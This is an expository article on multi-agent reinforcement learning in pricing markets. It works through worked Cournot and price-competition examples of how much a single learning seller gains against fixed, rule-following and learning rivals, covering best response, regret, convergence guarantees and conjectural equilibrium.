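# A single learning agent in a market of rivals that do not adapt: what multi-agent learning research predicts

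## One learner among unchanging rivals: the terms of the question

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies artificial agents in a shared environment, where each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. Herrmann and Abel, in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe its aim as finding the best decision rules for two or more such agents. In most of the research, all the agents learn at once and by the same method. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, pointed out that published results mostly concerned this "self-play". Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, made much the same observation about pricing agents built on large language models.

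Firms in a market rarely adopt new software at the same time, so for a while one firm has a system that learns while its competitors still use older software. The older software's behavior determines how much the learner gains, at whose expense, and for how long.

### An example market

Suppose four shops sell the same kettle on an online marketplace. Ash charges €30 and has not changed its price since spring. Birch runs a repricer, a program that changes prices automatically, set to match yesterday's lowest competing price. Cedar uses a repricer, bought some years ago, that tries different prices and gradually favors those that have earned the most. Dale, the learner, now installs a new system that learns from experience to earn more. The other three run legacy systems, meaning older software still in use beside a newer AI system.

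Markets like this are common. Firms in travel, entertainment and retail have moved to pricing software over the past decade, according to the OECD's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition in G7 Jurisdictions* (2025), and much of that software is simple. Calzolari and Hanspach (2024), in *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, catalogued 185 repricing tools from 130 firms and found that vendors advertised only 50 of them, or 27%, as self-learning. The true share may be lower, because nobody could check the vendors' marketing claims against the code. One tool lets a shop hold its price €5 above its cheapest competitor as long as it keeps a minimum margin. Others repeatedly undercut rivals by a small amount and jump back to a high price at regular intervals.

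### Agents, rewards and the Markov game

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of an objective, as each shop's pricing program does. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. Ash's policy is "charge €30", and Birch's is "charge yesterday's lowest competing price". The reward is the number the agent tries to make large, such as the day's profit. Owners can choose a reward other than profit. Calzolari and Hanspach found vendors that also offer to maximise turnover or meet stock targets, and a shop that rewards turnover will accept thinner margins.

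Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. Dale's system isn't told the right price, so it charges €28 for a few days, then €26, records what each price earned, and shifts toward the one that earned more. Some of those trials will earn less than the old price did.

A single agent's problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R$. If Dale were the only seller and had a limited stock of kettles, the state would be the number left, the action would be today's price, and the transition function would give the probability of each stock level tomorrow. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on today's state and action. $T$ and $R$ must also stay the same over time. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with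 the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

A Markov game extends this framework to several agents, each with its own reward, and the next state depends on all their actions. *Sequential Problems*, a chapter of a 2022 MIT textbook, gives the example of commuters choosing roads. Each road slows down as it fills, so each driver's best route depends on where the others go. The kettle market has the same structure because Dale's sales depend on four prices, and Dale sets only one.

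Now hold everyone else's policy still. The same chapter shows that the game then collapses into an ordinary MDP for the remaining agent. Write $i$ for that agent, $a_i$ for its action and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of all the others. The new transition and reward functions are

$$T'(s' \mid s, a_i) = T(s' \mid s, a_i, \pi_{-i}(s)), \qquad R'(s, a_i) = R_i(s, a_i, \pi_{-i}(s)).$$

Rivals that do not change are part of the environment, so methods designed for a single agent suffice against them, as *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) also concludes. If the rivals learn too, their joint policy $\pi_{-i}$ changes over time, and Dale's best policy changes with it.

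### Best response, equilibrium and regret

In the next few definitions, the market has only Dale and one rival, and each can charge either €30 or €25. The daily profits below are invented.

| Dale's price | Rival's price | Dale's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| €30 | €30 | €100 | €100 |
| €25 | €30 | €120 | €30 |
| €30 | €25 | €30 | €120 |
| €25 | €25 | €70 | €70 |

A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most, given what all the others do. If the rival is Ash, who charges €30 every day, Dale's best response is to charge €25. Switching from €30 to €25 earns Dale an extra €20 a day. That €20 is Dale's deviation gain, the amount an agent adds to its own payoff by switching policy while all the others keep theirs.

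A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Both shops charging €25 is an equilibrium, since a shop that raised its price to €30 alone would earn €30 instead of €70. Both charging €30 is not an equilibrium, even though both shops earn more there. Economists call a price supracompetitive if it is above the equilibrium price of the one-round market, as €30 is here. The definition of equilibrium does not guarantee that real sellers will reach one, and some games have several.

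Regret looks backward. It is how much less an agent earned than it would have with the best single action in hindsight, taking the others' actions as given. If $g_{j,t}$ is the reward that action $j$ would have brought in round $t$, and $i(t)$ is the action the agent actually took, then regret over $n$ rounds is

$$\max_j \sum_{t=1}^{n} g_{j,t} - \sum_{t=1}^{n} g_{i(t),t}.$$

Say Dale charges €30 for five days beside Ash and earns €500. Charging €25 throughout would have brought €600, so the regret is €100.

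Regret is calculated by "taking the others' actions as given", which can mislead when a rival reacts to the agent's choices. Suppose Birch replaces Ash, starting at €30 and then matching Dale's price of the day before. If Dale charges €30 for five days, Birch does too, and the formula again gives a regret of €100. But if Dale had charged €25 all week, Birch would have followed on the second day. Dale would have earned €120 once and €70 four times, or €400 in all, which is €100 less than it earned by charging €30. For this reason, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues warn that the standard definition of regret is no longer adequate once the other side adapts to what the agent does.

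### Four kinds of rival

Ash and Birch both run policies that never change, yet Dale's prospects beside them are very different. The research literature can blur this difference. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues classify tit-for-tat as "stationary". This strategy cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's last move. The label is correct because the rule stays the same, but the strategy's actions still change in response to the opponent's. It therefore helps to ask separately whether a rival's actions react to the learner's and whether its policy changes.

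| Rival | Do its actions react to the learner's? | Does its policy change? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rival | No | No | Ash, at €30 every day |
| Rule-following rival | Yes, by a set rule | No | Birch, matching yesterday's lowest price |
| Standard learner | Yes, through what it has earned or observed | Yes, by a set formula | Cedar, drifting toward prices that paid |
| Equally capable learner | Yes, perhaps at once | Yes, in ways hard to list in advance | A shop that buys the same system as Dale |

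A rival is fixed if Dale cannot influence how it sets its prices, even if those prices vary. A shop that charges €30 on weekdays and €27 on Sundays is fixed, and so is one that draws its price at random from the same range each morning.

Calzolari and Hanspach call rule-following rivals "fixed-rule" repricers, a name easily confused with fixed rivals. Birch can still be part of a Markov decision process if Dale's system includes yesterday's prices in the state. Dale then has to account for how today's price affects Birch's price tomorrow, which a comparison of one day's profits leaves out.

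Standard learners adapt through a set statistical update. Bichler and colleagues use the term for pricing algorithms, other than language models, that update their policies or action probabilities from market feedback. A well-known example is Q-learning. The program keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, one for each pairing of a state with an action, and each estimate stands for the total future reward that should follow from taking that action in that state. After earning $r$ and arriving in a new state $s'$, the program adjusts one entry:

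$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,].$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how far each new experience moves the estimate, and $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts. A bandit algorithm is simpler because it ignores states. It records how much each action has earned, and balances repeating the best one so far against trying those it has hardly used. If Cedar runs either program, Dale's prices affect its choices only through Cedar's own earnings. When Dale undercuts, Cedar's current price earns less, the estimate for that price falls, and Cedar eventually changes its price. Some standard learners also use the rival's observed price, so they can calculate what every other price would have earned that day.

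An equally capable learner can do whatever the first learner can, which may include reasoning about the other learner. Bichler and colleagues distinguish learners that can reason this way from those that cannot. Cedar's update formula has no step for predicting a competitor's response, whereas an agent built on a language model can form a hypothesis in words about that response. Such an agent may pass up a profitable undercut today because it expects the undercut to lower the competitor's prices later.

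People who describe such a market often call the competitors' software "unmodified", meaning that nobody has edited or replaced the program. That is true of Ash, Birch and Cedar alike, but an unmodified program can still change its prices or even its policy. Birch's repricer will cut its price tomorrow if Dale cuts today. Cedar's may hold quite a different policy by next month, because the program updates its own policy. To predict how Dale will fare, one has to know what each legacy system takes as input and whether it stores anything from one day to the next, since its age and version number will not help much.

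### Three meanings of "beating" a rival

Saying that a learner "beat" the older systems could mean that it earned more than before, earned more than they did, or drove them out of the market. Dale's move to €25 beside Ash achieves the first two immediately, because Dale's profit rises from €100 to €120 while Ash's falls to €30. Whether Ash then closes depends on Ash's rent and savings, which the profit table does not include.

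Any of the three can happen alone. In a game that Shoham and colleagues use to make a different point, an agent earns more than before but still trails its rival. The leader chooses Up or Down, and the follower chooses Left or Right. Down gives the leader more than Up whatever the follower does, and the follower's best response to Down is Left, which gives the leader 2 and the follower 1. But if the leader keeps playing Up regardless, an attentive follower will switch to Right, and then the leader gets 3 and the follower 2. The follower still trails by 1, but both earn more than before, so the leader's gain does not come at the follower's expense. Sticking to an action so that others must adapt to it is called commitment, and it helps only when the other side responds. Against a fixed rival that always plays Left, the leader would get 1 from Up and 2 from Down.

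In a price war, the winning seller tends to earn more than its rival but no more than it did before. Dale's profit might fall from €100 to €70 while the profit of a rival with higher costs falls from €100 to €40. A seller can also drive a rival out while earning less than the rival and less than it did before. If Dale sells below cost and loses €50 a day, and Ash loses only €20 a day but has no reserves, Ash closes first.

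The distinction also affects what a learner is likely to do. A system whose reward is its own profit is not rewarded for a competitor's losses in themselves. It will harm a rival when that is profitable, and leave the rival alone or even help it when that is more profitable. The distinction disappears in a zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors, where one side's win is the other's loss, but markets are seldom zero-sum.

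### An early statement of the claim

The idea that a learner profits from competitors that have stopped adapting goes back at least to 2003, when Vidal remarked in *Learning in Multiagent Systems* that if every agent in a system had stopped learning, a newcomer that did learn would find it "very easy" to "take advantage" of them. Vidal was discussing how deeply agents should model one another. An agent can ignore the others, predict their actions from their past behaviour, or also model how they predict. Each extra layer of modelling takes far more computation and brings less benefit as the other agents add layers too, so an agent might reasonably decide to stop. But because a newcomer could exploit a market in which everyone had stopped, Vidal concluded that some agents should keep learning some of the time.

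This was an aside, not a finding. In *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy*, Vidal and Durfee simulated buyers and sellers, none of which had stopped learning. Even the simplest sellers set their prices by reinforcement learning and never completely stopped experimenting, which makes them standard learners.

Vidal's claim also assumes, without saying so, that the agents did not stop at a Nash equilibrium. If they had, a learner that replaced one of them could not gain by deviating. With the rival frozen at €25, Dale can do no better than €25. "Take advantage" could mean any of the three things that "beat" can mean, though the most natural reading is a higher profit for the newcomer. "Very easy" describes the search for a better policy, not how much that policy would be worth.

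## Calculating what a learner can gain from fixed rivals

When the rivals are fixed, arithmetic is enough to show what a better policy is worth.

### Folding the rivals into the environment

The reduction to a single-agent problem given earlier assumed that each rival takes one definite action in each state. Some sellers are less regular, and the general version averages over everything they might do. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes the learner's new transition function as

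$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big( \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s) \Big)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $\pi_j(a_j \mid s)$ is the probability that rival $j$ takes action $a_j$ in state $s$. To use the formula, list every combination of actions the rivals might take, and multiply their separate probabilities to get the chance of each combination. Then work out where the market would go if the learner's action met that combination, and add up the results, weighting each by its chance. The learner's reward function comes from the same kind of average.

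Suppose Dale's only rival tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to charge €30 or €25. According to the profit table above, Dale earns €100 or €30 by charging €30, an average of €65 a day. Charging €25 earns €120 or €70, an average of €95. Dale therefore only has to choose between two prices with fixed average profits, and Dale's system can find the better one without knowing that the rival or the coin exists.

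A rival's price may also depend on information its program stores. The reduction still works if this memory is finite and the learner's state includes it. For example, if a rival shop cuts its price on Sundays, Dale's system needs to know the day of the week. If the rival follows a private list of daily prices, Dale's system can observe each price but not the rival's position in the list. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent must infer part of the state from its observations. This is usually harder to solve, but it still involves only one agent.

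Garrido-Merchán's proposition also states that the optimal policy of the reduced problem is a best response to the rivals. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) uses the same equivalence to conclude that there is always at least one best response for the learner to find.

Birch's price-matching rule fits the reduction too, but it requires a different calculation because Dale can influence what Birch does. Against a fixed rival, with no stock limits or customer loyalty to carry over, Dale's action today has no effect on tomorrow, so Dale can pick the action that earns the most in a day and repeat it.

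### What the convergence theorems guarantee

A learner beside fixed rivals inherits the guarantees that researchers have proved for single agents. The best known concerns Q-learning. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states it, the program's estimates converge to the true values with probability one in any finite, discounted Markov decision process with bounded rewards, provided that the program tries every action in every state infinitely often and that its step sizes $\alpha_t$ satisfy

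$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$$

for each pairing of a state with an action. The first sum ensures that the steps are large enough in total to undo a bad starting estimate. The second makes them shrink fast enough for random noise to average out. A step size of $1/n$ on the $n$th trial meets both conditions. A constant step size of 0.1 fails the second, so the estimates can keep jittering around the right values. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that the first sum already forces infinitely many trials, because a pairing that the program stops trying adds nothing more to it.

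The "infinitely often" condition is hard to approximate for a shop that changes its price once a day, and the theorem gives no date by which Dale will be charging €25. It also assumes that the program keeps a separate estimate for every pairing. Systems with too many states for that use function approximation, in which a formula or a neural network estimates many values at once. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) notes that Q-learning can then be unstable even with a linear formula, and that theory does not yet fully explain the neural-network version. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) finds that convergence requires "far more structure" outside a few standard settings. A deep-learning system can therefore lack a guarantee of convergence even when its competitor never changes its price.

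The guarantee also no longer holds once the rivals start to learn, because the values the program is estimating then change as it gets closer to them. Garrido-Merchán calls this a failure of the modeling assumption, which better programming will not fix.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), following Bowling and Veloso, calls a learning algorithm "rational" if it converges to a best response whenever the other players settle on unchanging policies. Q-learning meets this definition. A rational learner eventually earns the most it can against such rivals, though they may still earn more than it does.

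### The formula for deviation gain

Let $u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ be agent $i$'s expected payoff when it follows policy $\pi_i$ and the others follow $\pi_{-i}$. If the agent switches to $\pi_i'$, its deviation gain is

$$u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

The largest possible gain comes from switching to a best response:

$$G_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

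$G_i$ is never negative, because the agent can always keep its old policy. It is zero for every agent exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of research that studies games through simulation, calls $G_i$ the player's "regret". The hindsight measure defined earlier has the same name, but it holds fixed the actions the others actually took, while $G_i$ holds their policies fixed.

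Calculating $G_i$ exactly requires an exact best response, which is impractical to find in large games. Researchers instead train an approximate one, and *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) notes that this gives only a lower bound on $G_i$. If Dale's new system adds €20 a day, the largest available gain is at least €20 a day. If it adds nothing, the training may still have missed a gain.

### Two sellers, one of them fixed

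The standard textbook market for this calculation is the Cournot duopoly, in which two sellers of the same good choose how much to produce and the price depends on their total output. Let the price be 100 minus total output, and let each unit cost 10 to make. If the learner produces $q$ and its rival produces $r$, the learner's profit is

$$q\,(100 - q - r) - 10q = q\,(90 - q - r).$$

Both sellers start at an output of 20. The price is 60, each unit earns a margin of 50, and each seller makes 1,000.

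Now the rival stays at 20 while the other seller learns. Setting the derivative of the learner's profit to zero gives $90 - r - 2q = 0$, so the best output is

$$b = \frac{90 - r}{2}.$$

With $r = 20$, the learner produces 35. Total output rises to 55, the price falls to 45 and the margin falls to 35. The learner earns 35 × 35 = 1,225 and the rival earns 20 × 35 = 700.

The learner's deviation gain is 225. Its lead over the rival is 525, but 300 of that is the rival's loss, so the lead overstates how much the learner gained from learning. Together the two sellers earn 75 less than before, while buyers get more of the good at a lower price. The fixed rival's loss therefore covers all of the learner's gain and part of the buyers' discount.

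The learner's profit equals $b^2 - (q - b)^2$, so moving from any old output $q$ to the best output $b$ adds $(b - q)^2$. Here the old output was 15 units too low, so learning adds $15^2 = 225$. Had it been 5 units too low, learning would have added only 25. The gain therefore depends mostly on how badly the seller's old software was tuned to its rivals. The formula also holds for several fixed rivals if $r$ is their combined output.

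Suppose the rival now gets a learning system. Its best response to 35 is 27.5, which lowers the price to 37.5 and the first learner's profit to 962.50, already below the 1,000 it made before either firm learned. The first learner then cuts its output to 31.25, the rival raises its own to about 29.4, and the two converge on 30 each, where the price is 40 and both earn 900. Cournot discussed this back-and-forth in the nineteenth century, as Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025) recount in *Evolving Rules*.

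Rawat simulated the same market at one-tenth scale, with two Q-learners choosing whole-number outputs from 0 to 9. Over the last 5,000 of 50,000 rounds, averaged across 20 runs, they produced 2.95 units and earned 9.1, equivalent to 29.5 and 910 at full scale. The learners had no memory of earlier rounds, so neither could base its output on the other's past choices. Learners with memory may behave differently.

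Both sellers end up worse off than they began because the starting point was not an equilibrium. Both were holding back output to keep the price at a supracompetitive 60. The learner profited by raising its output while the rival continued to hold back. Compared with the start, the learner makes 225 more per period while the rival stays fixed, and 100 less once both have settled at an output of 30 each. The gain from each period with a fixed rival therefore offsets the losses from two and a quarter later periods, ignoring the short adjustment in between.

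### When the fixed rival earns more

In the example the rival happened to be fixed at a low output. The results look quite different at other outputs.

| Rival's fixed output | Learner's best output | Price | Learner's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 45 | 1,225 | 700 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| 45 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 506.25 | 1,012.50 |
| 60 | 15 | 25 | 225 | 900 |

If the rival is fixed at the equilibrium output of 30, a learner already producing 30 has nothing to gain. A learner producing 20 could increase its profit by 100 by switching to 30, but it would then only match the rival's profit.

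A rival fixed at 45 earns twice as much as the learner. The two sellers have the same costs and get the same price, so whichever sells more earns more. The learner's best output is larger than the rival's only when the rival produces less than 30, so the learner will earn less than a rival fixed above 30 however well it learns. It could match the profit of a rival at 45 only by producing so much that the price fell to cost and both earned nothing.

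The fixed rival benefits here from being committed to its output. Against a seller that always adapts, a rival with a fixed output of $r$ earns $r(90 - r)/2$, which is largest at $r = 45$. Economists call the fixed seller a Stackelberg leader and the adapting seller the follower. Garrido-Merchán gives a small game in which the leader's equilibrium payoff is 2, but a leader that commits to choosing between its two actions by coin toss gets 3.5, provided that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. The follower must be able to observe the commitment. A learner that settles on its best response through experience meets this condition without seeing the rival's code, because the rival's output affects the learner's profits. Garrido-Merchán also lists frozen weights, meaning a trained network whose stored numbers no longer change, as a form of credible commitment. Old software that nobody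 can retune may have the same effect.

The rival doesn't have to plan any of this. Ding and colleagues study firms that copy whichever output earned the most in the previous period. Earlier theory shows that if every firm does this and occasionally makes a mistake, they end up in the long run at the output where price equals cost. In the market above, each firm then produces 45 and earns no profit. If a learner replaces one of the two firms, it cuts its output to 22.5 and earns 506.25, a deviation gain more than twice the earlier 225. But the other firm's profit rises from zero to 1,012.50, and it stays at 45 because its own output is now the most profitable. This fits a result by Schipper that Ding and colleagues cite, which is that where the two kinds of firm coexist, imitators earn more in the long run than firms that best-respond. If firms can switch rules, either rule can take over the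 market.

The learner does better when sellers set prices instead of quantities. von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, showed that under fairly general conditions the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would if both moved at once. The learner's 506.25 is an example of the second outcome, since it would earn 900 if both moved at once. Another market from Rawat's survey, in which two sellers offer similar but not identical products, gives the first outcome. Each sells 10 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, and each unit costs 1. In equilibrium both charge 4 and earn 18. The best price for the rival to commit to is about 4.21, and the learner's best response is about 4.05. The rival then earns 18.08 and the learner 18.65, both more than in equilibrium. The learner gains because it can undercut a rival that keeps its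 price high, whereas a rival that keeps its output high leaves it less of the market to serve.

### Equilibrium as a defense

In a two-player zero-sum game, a firm that can't keep adapting can protect itself by fixing its software at an equilibrium policy. Shapley proved in 1953 that every such discounted game has a value, and that each player has a policy that secures its side of that value on average, whatever the opponent does. For example, someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability breaks even against anybody. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) calls this property "unbeatability".

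This protection also limits what the player can gain. It only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, when playing paper would win every round. But a best response to one opponent may be easy for another to exploit. Rawat reports results from Littman's simulated soccer game, in which players faced an adversarial challenger. A Q-learning player won none of its games because its moves were fully predictable. A player trained with minimax-Q, a variant that aims for the equilibrium policy, won 37.5%. The minimax-Q player also won more often than the Q-learning player against a hand-built opponent, 53.7% to 26.1%, so its caution did not put it at a disadvantage in that match.

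Sellers in a market have no such protection. A seller fixed at the equilibrium output of 30 earns 900 only as long as the other seller also produces 30. If the other seller installs software that maximizes turnover, an option some vendors offer, its best output is 35, and the equilibrium seller's profit drops to 750. If the other seller produced 60, the price would fall to 10 and both would earn nothing. A learner rewarded for profit has no reason to do either, because its best response to 30 is 30. The equilibrium seller therefore depends on the other seller pursuing its own profit, which the equilibrium seller cannot control.

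*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests when the world is positive-sum?* (2026) notes that when a game has several equilibria, two players who each choose an equilibrium strategy may both end up below their security level, the payoff each could guarantee on its own. For example, two drivers meeting on a narrow road will crash if one always keeps left and the other always keeps right, even though each is following an equilibrium strategy. Most markets have more than two sellers, and according to *Securing Equal Share* (2024), equilibrium strategies in games with more than two players give no meaningful protection against opponents who are not playing an equilibrium.

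### When it pays to model the rivals

The calculations so far assumed that the rival's output was known. In practice, a learner has to find its best response from experience, either by watching only its own profits or by also tracking what its rivals do. Vidal and Durfee tested how much the tracking helped. The rivals in their tests were never fixed, but the results help explain when a simple learner is enough.

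The simulated market was a simplified version of the University of Michigan Digital Library, where software agents bought and sold information services such as web searches. Copying information costs almost nothing, so supply was effectively unlimited and sellers competed on price and quality. In each auction, a buyer requested a service, every seller bid a price, and the buyer chose one bid and paid. The buyer found out how good the service was only after paying. Everyone could see all the bids and which one won.

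Vidal and Durfee built agents at three levels of sophistication.

| Level | What the agent learns | What its designers built in |
|---|---|---|
| 0-level | Which of its own actions pay, from rewards alone | Nothing about other agents |
| 1-level | What each other agent tends to do, from its past actions | How to act once it has predicted the others' actions |
| 2-level | What the other agents expect one another to do | How the others choose their actions, and how to act in response |

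A 0-level seller keeps a running estimate of the profit from each price it might bid, much as Cedar's program does. A 1-level seller records the recent bids of every other seller and the prices each buyer has accepted. It multiplies the profit from each possible bid by the estimated chance of winning, and makes the bid with the highest result. A 2-level seller assumes that its competitors are 1-level, predicts their bids, and picks the most profitable bid that still wins. Buyers do not compete with one another in this market, so they never need to go beyond level 1. A 1-level buyer remembers the quality each seller has delivered.

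Every test had 5 buyers and 8 sellers. The buyers valued a product at three times its quality minus its price. Each seller delivered a fixed quality, and its cost equaled that quality. For each mix of agents, Vidal and Durfee ran 100 simulations of 10,000 auctions and averaged the results. By the end, the 0-level agents took a random action 5% of the time and used a step size of 0.1.

When all agents were 0-level and all sellers delivered the same quality, prices settled at an equilibrium. When quality differed, prices kept fluctuating. Buyers could judge a product only by its price, so sellers of poor products could charge as much as sellers of good ones, and high-quality sellers lost money.

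Vidal and Durfee then made one seller 1-level. It had no advantage when all sellers delivered the same quality, but its advantage grew as their qualities diverged. When the buyers were 0-level, it earned much more than a 0-level seller with the same costs, partly by taking sales from that seller and partly by overcharging buyers.

This advantage depended on who else was in the market. Once more than four sellers were 1-level, a remaining 0-level seller earned more than a comparable 1-level one, because the 1-level sellers were mostly competing with each other. Making the buyers 1-level also reversed the result. The 1-level seller would then have done better with no model of the buyers, because it still treated them as 0-level and charged too much. The buyers now knew what quality to expect and went to cheaper 0-level sellers.

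A 2-level seller facing 1-level buyers and sellers won an overwhelming share of the auctions, even against some competitors with slightly better products. It lost this advantage only when their quality was more than one unit higher. But Vidal and Durfee gave this seller perfect models of the others, so the result shows the benefit of perfect foresight and is weak evidence of how well a seller would do if it had to learn its models.

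Vidal and Durfee's most practical finding was a way to predict a 1-level seller's advantage from price volatility, which they defined as the number of times the price changed from one auction to the next, divided by the number of auctions. Among 0-level buyers and sellers, the share of auctions that a lone 1-level seller won rose linearly with volatility. The slope depended on whether buyers preferred the lower or the higher of the competing prices, with five of the seller mixes on one line and the other two on another. In principle, a seller could multiply the volatility by the right slope to estimate how often it would win, though not how much profit it would make. It would need to know what kinds of agents it faced, because other populations gave different slopes. It would also need to use the volatility after its own upgrade to 1-level, although a single upgrade barely changed volatility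 when there were more than about five other sellers.

Vidal and Durfee attribute the pattern to how fast each seller learns. A 0-level seller learns what its competitors are doing only indirectly, through its own wins and losses. A 1-level seller watches their bids, so it needs fewer auctions to form an accurate picture of their behavior. Both have enough time to do this when the market changes slowly, but only the 1-level seller does when it changes quickly.

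Ash charges €30 every day, so prices change only when Dale changes them, and a 0-level learner has all the time it needs to find the best response. Volatility is a less reliable guide to whether such a learner can succeed when a fixed rival draws its price at random each morning. Prices then change almost daily, but the rival's policy stays the same, so a 0-level learner can still find the best response by averaging over enough days. Tracking the rival's prices would only help it find that response sooner.

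## Checking whether the learner will find that gain

A deviation gain can exist for years without the learner finding it. To find it, the learner has to try other actions, which costs money, and it usually has to judge the results from its own sales alone. If the learner is large, its actions also change the prices it is learning from.

### What experiments cost and what they reveal

Suppose Dale has one rival and sells $100 - 4p + 2r$ kettles a day, where $p$ is Dale's price and $r$ is the rival's, and each kettle costs Dale €10. If the rival always charges €30, Dale earns €800 a day by also charging €30 and €900 by charging €25, the best price. Dale can find the best price only by varying its own. Each day it charges €2 more or less than the best price, it loses 4 × 2² = €16 in profit. Wu and Zeevi (2026) call this loss an "exploration tax" in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*.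 It equals the slope of demand times the variance of the experimental prices.

Experimenting costs a lone seller only a modest amount. Wu and Zeevi cite earlier proofs that a near-optimal seller's total price variation needs to grow only with the square root of its time horizon, so a horizon 100 times longer requires ten times as much experimenting. Dale counts as a lone seller because its rival is fixed. Still, a learner that expects little from a trial may reasonably skip it. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) notes that agents who act optimally can end up with wrong beliefs when experiments are costly.

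Dale can misjudge how its price affects sales if its experiments coincide with the rival's price changes, even when the rival does not adapt. Suppose the rival charges €30 from Monday to Saturday and €27 on Sundays, and Dale tries €25 only on Sundays. Dale sells 40 kettles on an ordinary day and 54 on a Sunday, so it estimates that each euro off its price brings in 2.8 more customers. The true figure is 4, but the rival's Sunday discount hid part of the effect. Dale then settles on a price of about €27 and gains €82 a day of the available €100.

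In general, a seller that leaves its rival's price out of the calculation estimates a slope of

$$\hat\beta = \beta + \gamma k,$$

where $\beta$ is the true effect of its own price, $\gamma$ is the effect of the rival's price, and $k$ is how far the rival's price tends to move when its own moves by one euro. In the Sunday example, $-4 + 2 \times 0.6 = -2.8$. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, show that the bias disappears if the seller observes every rival's price or if the experiments are independent. They also give reasons to expect coincidences. Amazon limits how often software can update prices, which pushes sellers towards batch updates at the same hours, and many repricing tools reset prices at night.

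### When the learner moves the price it is learning about

In *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning*, Wellman and Hu (1998) studied a learner whose own trades move the market. In their simulated exchange economy, several agents each start with a stock of goods and trade to get a mix they prefer. The agents state how much they want to buy or sell, and an auction for each good finds the price at which demand equals supply.

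Most of the agents are reactive price-takers. They form an expectation of each price and choose the best trade at that price, ignoring any effect of their own trade on it. One strategic learner instead models the price of each good as a straight line,

$$\hat p = \alpha + \beta z,$$

where $z$ is the amount it wants to buy, or a negative number if it wants to sell. The learner picks the trade that would be best if the line were right, then corrects the line when it sees the actual price $p$. A standard form of that correction is

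$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + g\,(p - \hat p), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + h\,z\,(p - \hat p),$$

with small positive step sizes $g$ and $h$. Both coefficients stop changing once the prediction error is zero.

The economy reliably settled into what Wellman and Hu call a conjectural equilibrium. Let $C_i(a_i)$ be what agent $i$ expects to observe if it takes action $a_i$, and $s_i(a^*)$ what it does observe when everyone plays $a^*$. The conditions are

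$$a_i^* \text{ maximises } U_i(a_i, C_i(a_i)), \qquad C_i(a_i^*) = s_i(a^*) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Each agent does the best it can given its beliefs $C_i$, and those beliefs correctly predict what it sees. They can still be wrong about actions the agent does not take. The learner's final outcome depended heavily on its initial belief, and it could end up better or worse off than if it had never tried to model the others.

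Modelling can backfire, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, after accounting for the rivals' fixed output, the price is 120 minus the learner's output $q$, and producing $q$ units costs $q^2$. The learner believes the price is $a - Bq$. It adjusts $a$ until its predictions match the actual price, but never varies its output enough to test $B$.

| Believed slope $B$ | Output | Price, both expected and observed | Profit |
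|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (price-taker) | 40 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 1 (the truth) | 30 | 90 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 24 | 96 | 1,728 |
| 3 | 20 | 100 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 15 | 105 | 1,350 |

A learner with a roughly correct belief earns more than it would by price-taking, but one that starts with $B = 5$ and $a = 180$ earns 250 less. It produces 15 units and expects a price of 105, which is the price it gets. Producing 30 units would raise its profit by 450, at a price of 90, but the learner believes the price would fall to 30 and leave it no profit. It therefore avoids the experiment that would correct its belief.

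Smaller trials are safer but slower. At 16 units the learner would expect a price of 100 but see 104. If random demand shifts the price by about 10 from day to day, it would need around 25 days at that output for the gap to reach twice its standard error. Steady random exploration eventually helps. In the information economy of Vidal and Durfee, such resting points were seldom the best available and lasted only until an agent found a better price by chance. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* points out, however, that if the learner's model has the wrong form, its beliefs can stay wrong and depend on its own actions even if it never stops experimenting.

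The other agents in Wellman and Hu's economy revise their price expectations as the learner's trades move the market, so they are not strictly fixed. This may cause some of the learner's difficulty, but the trap also exists in the invented market, where all the rivals are fixed.

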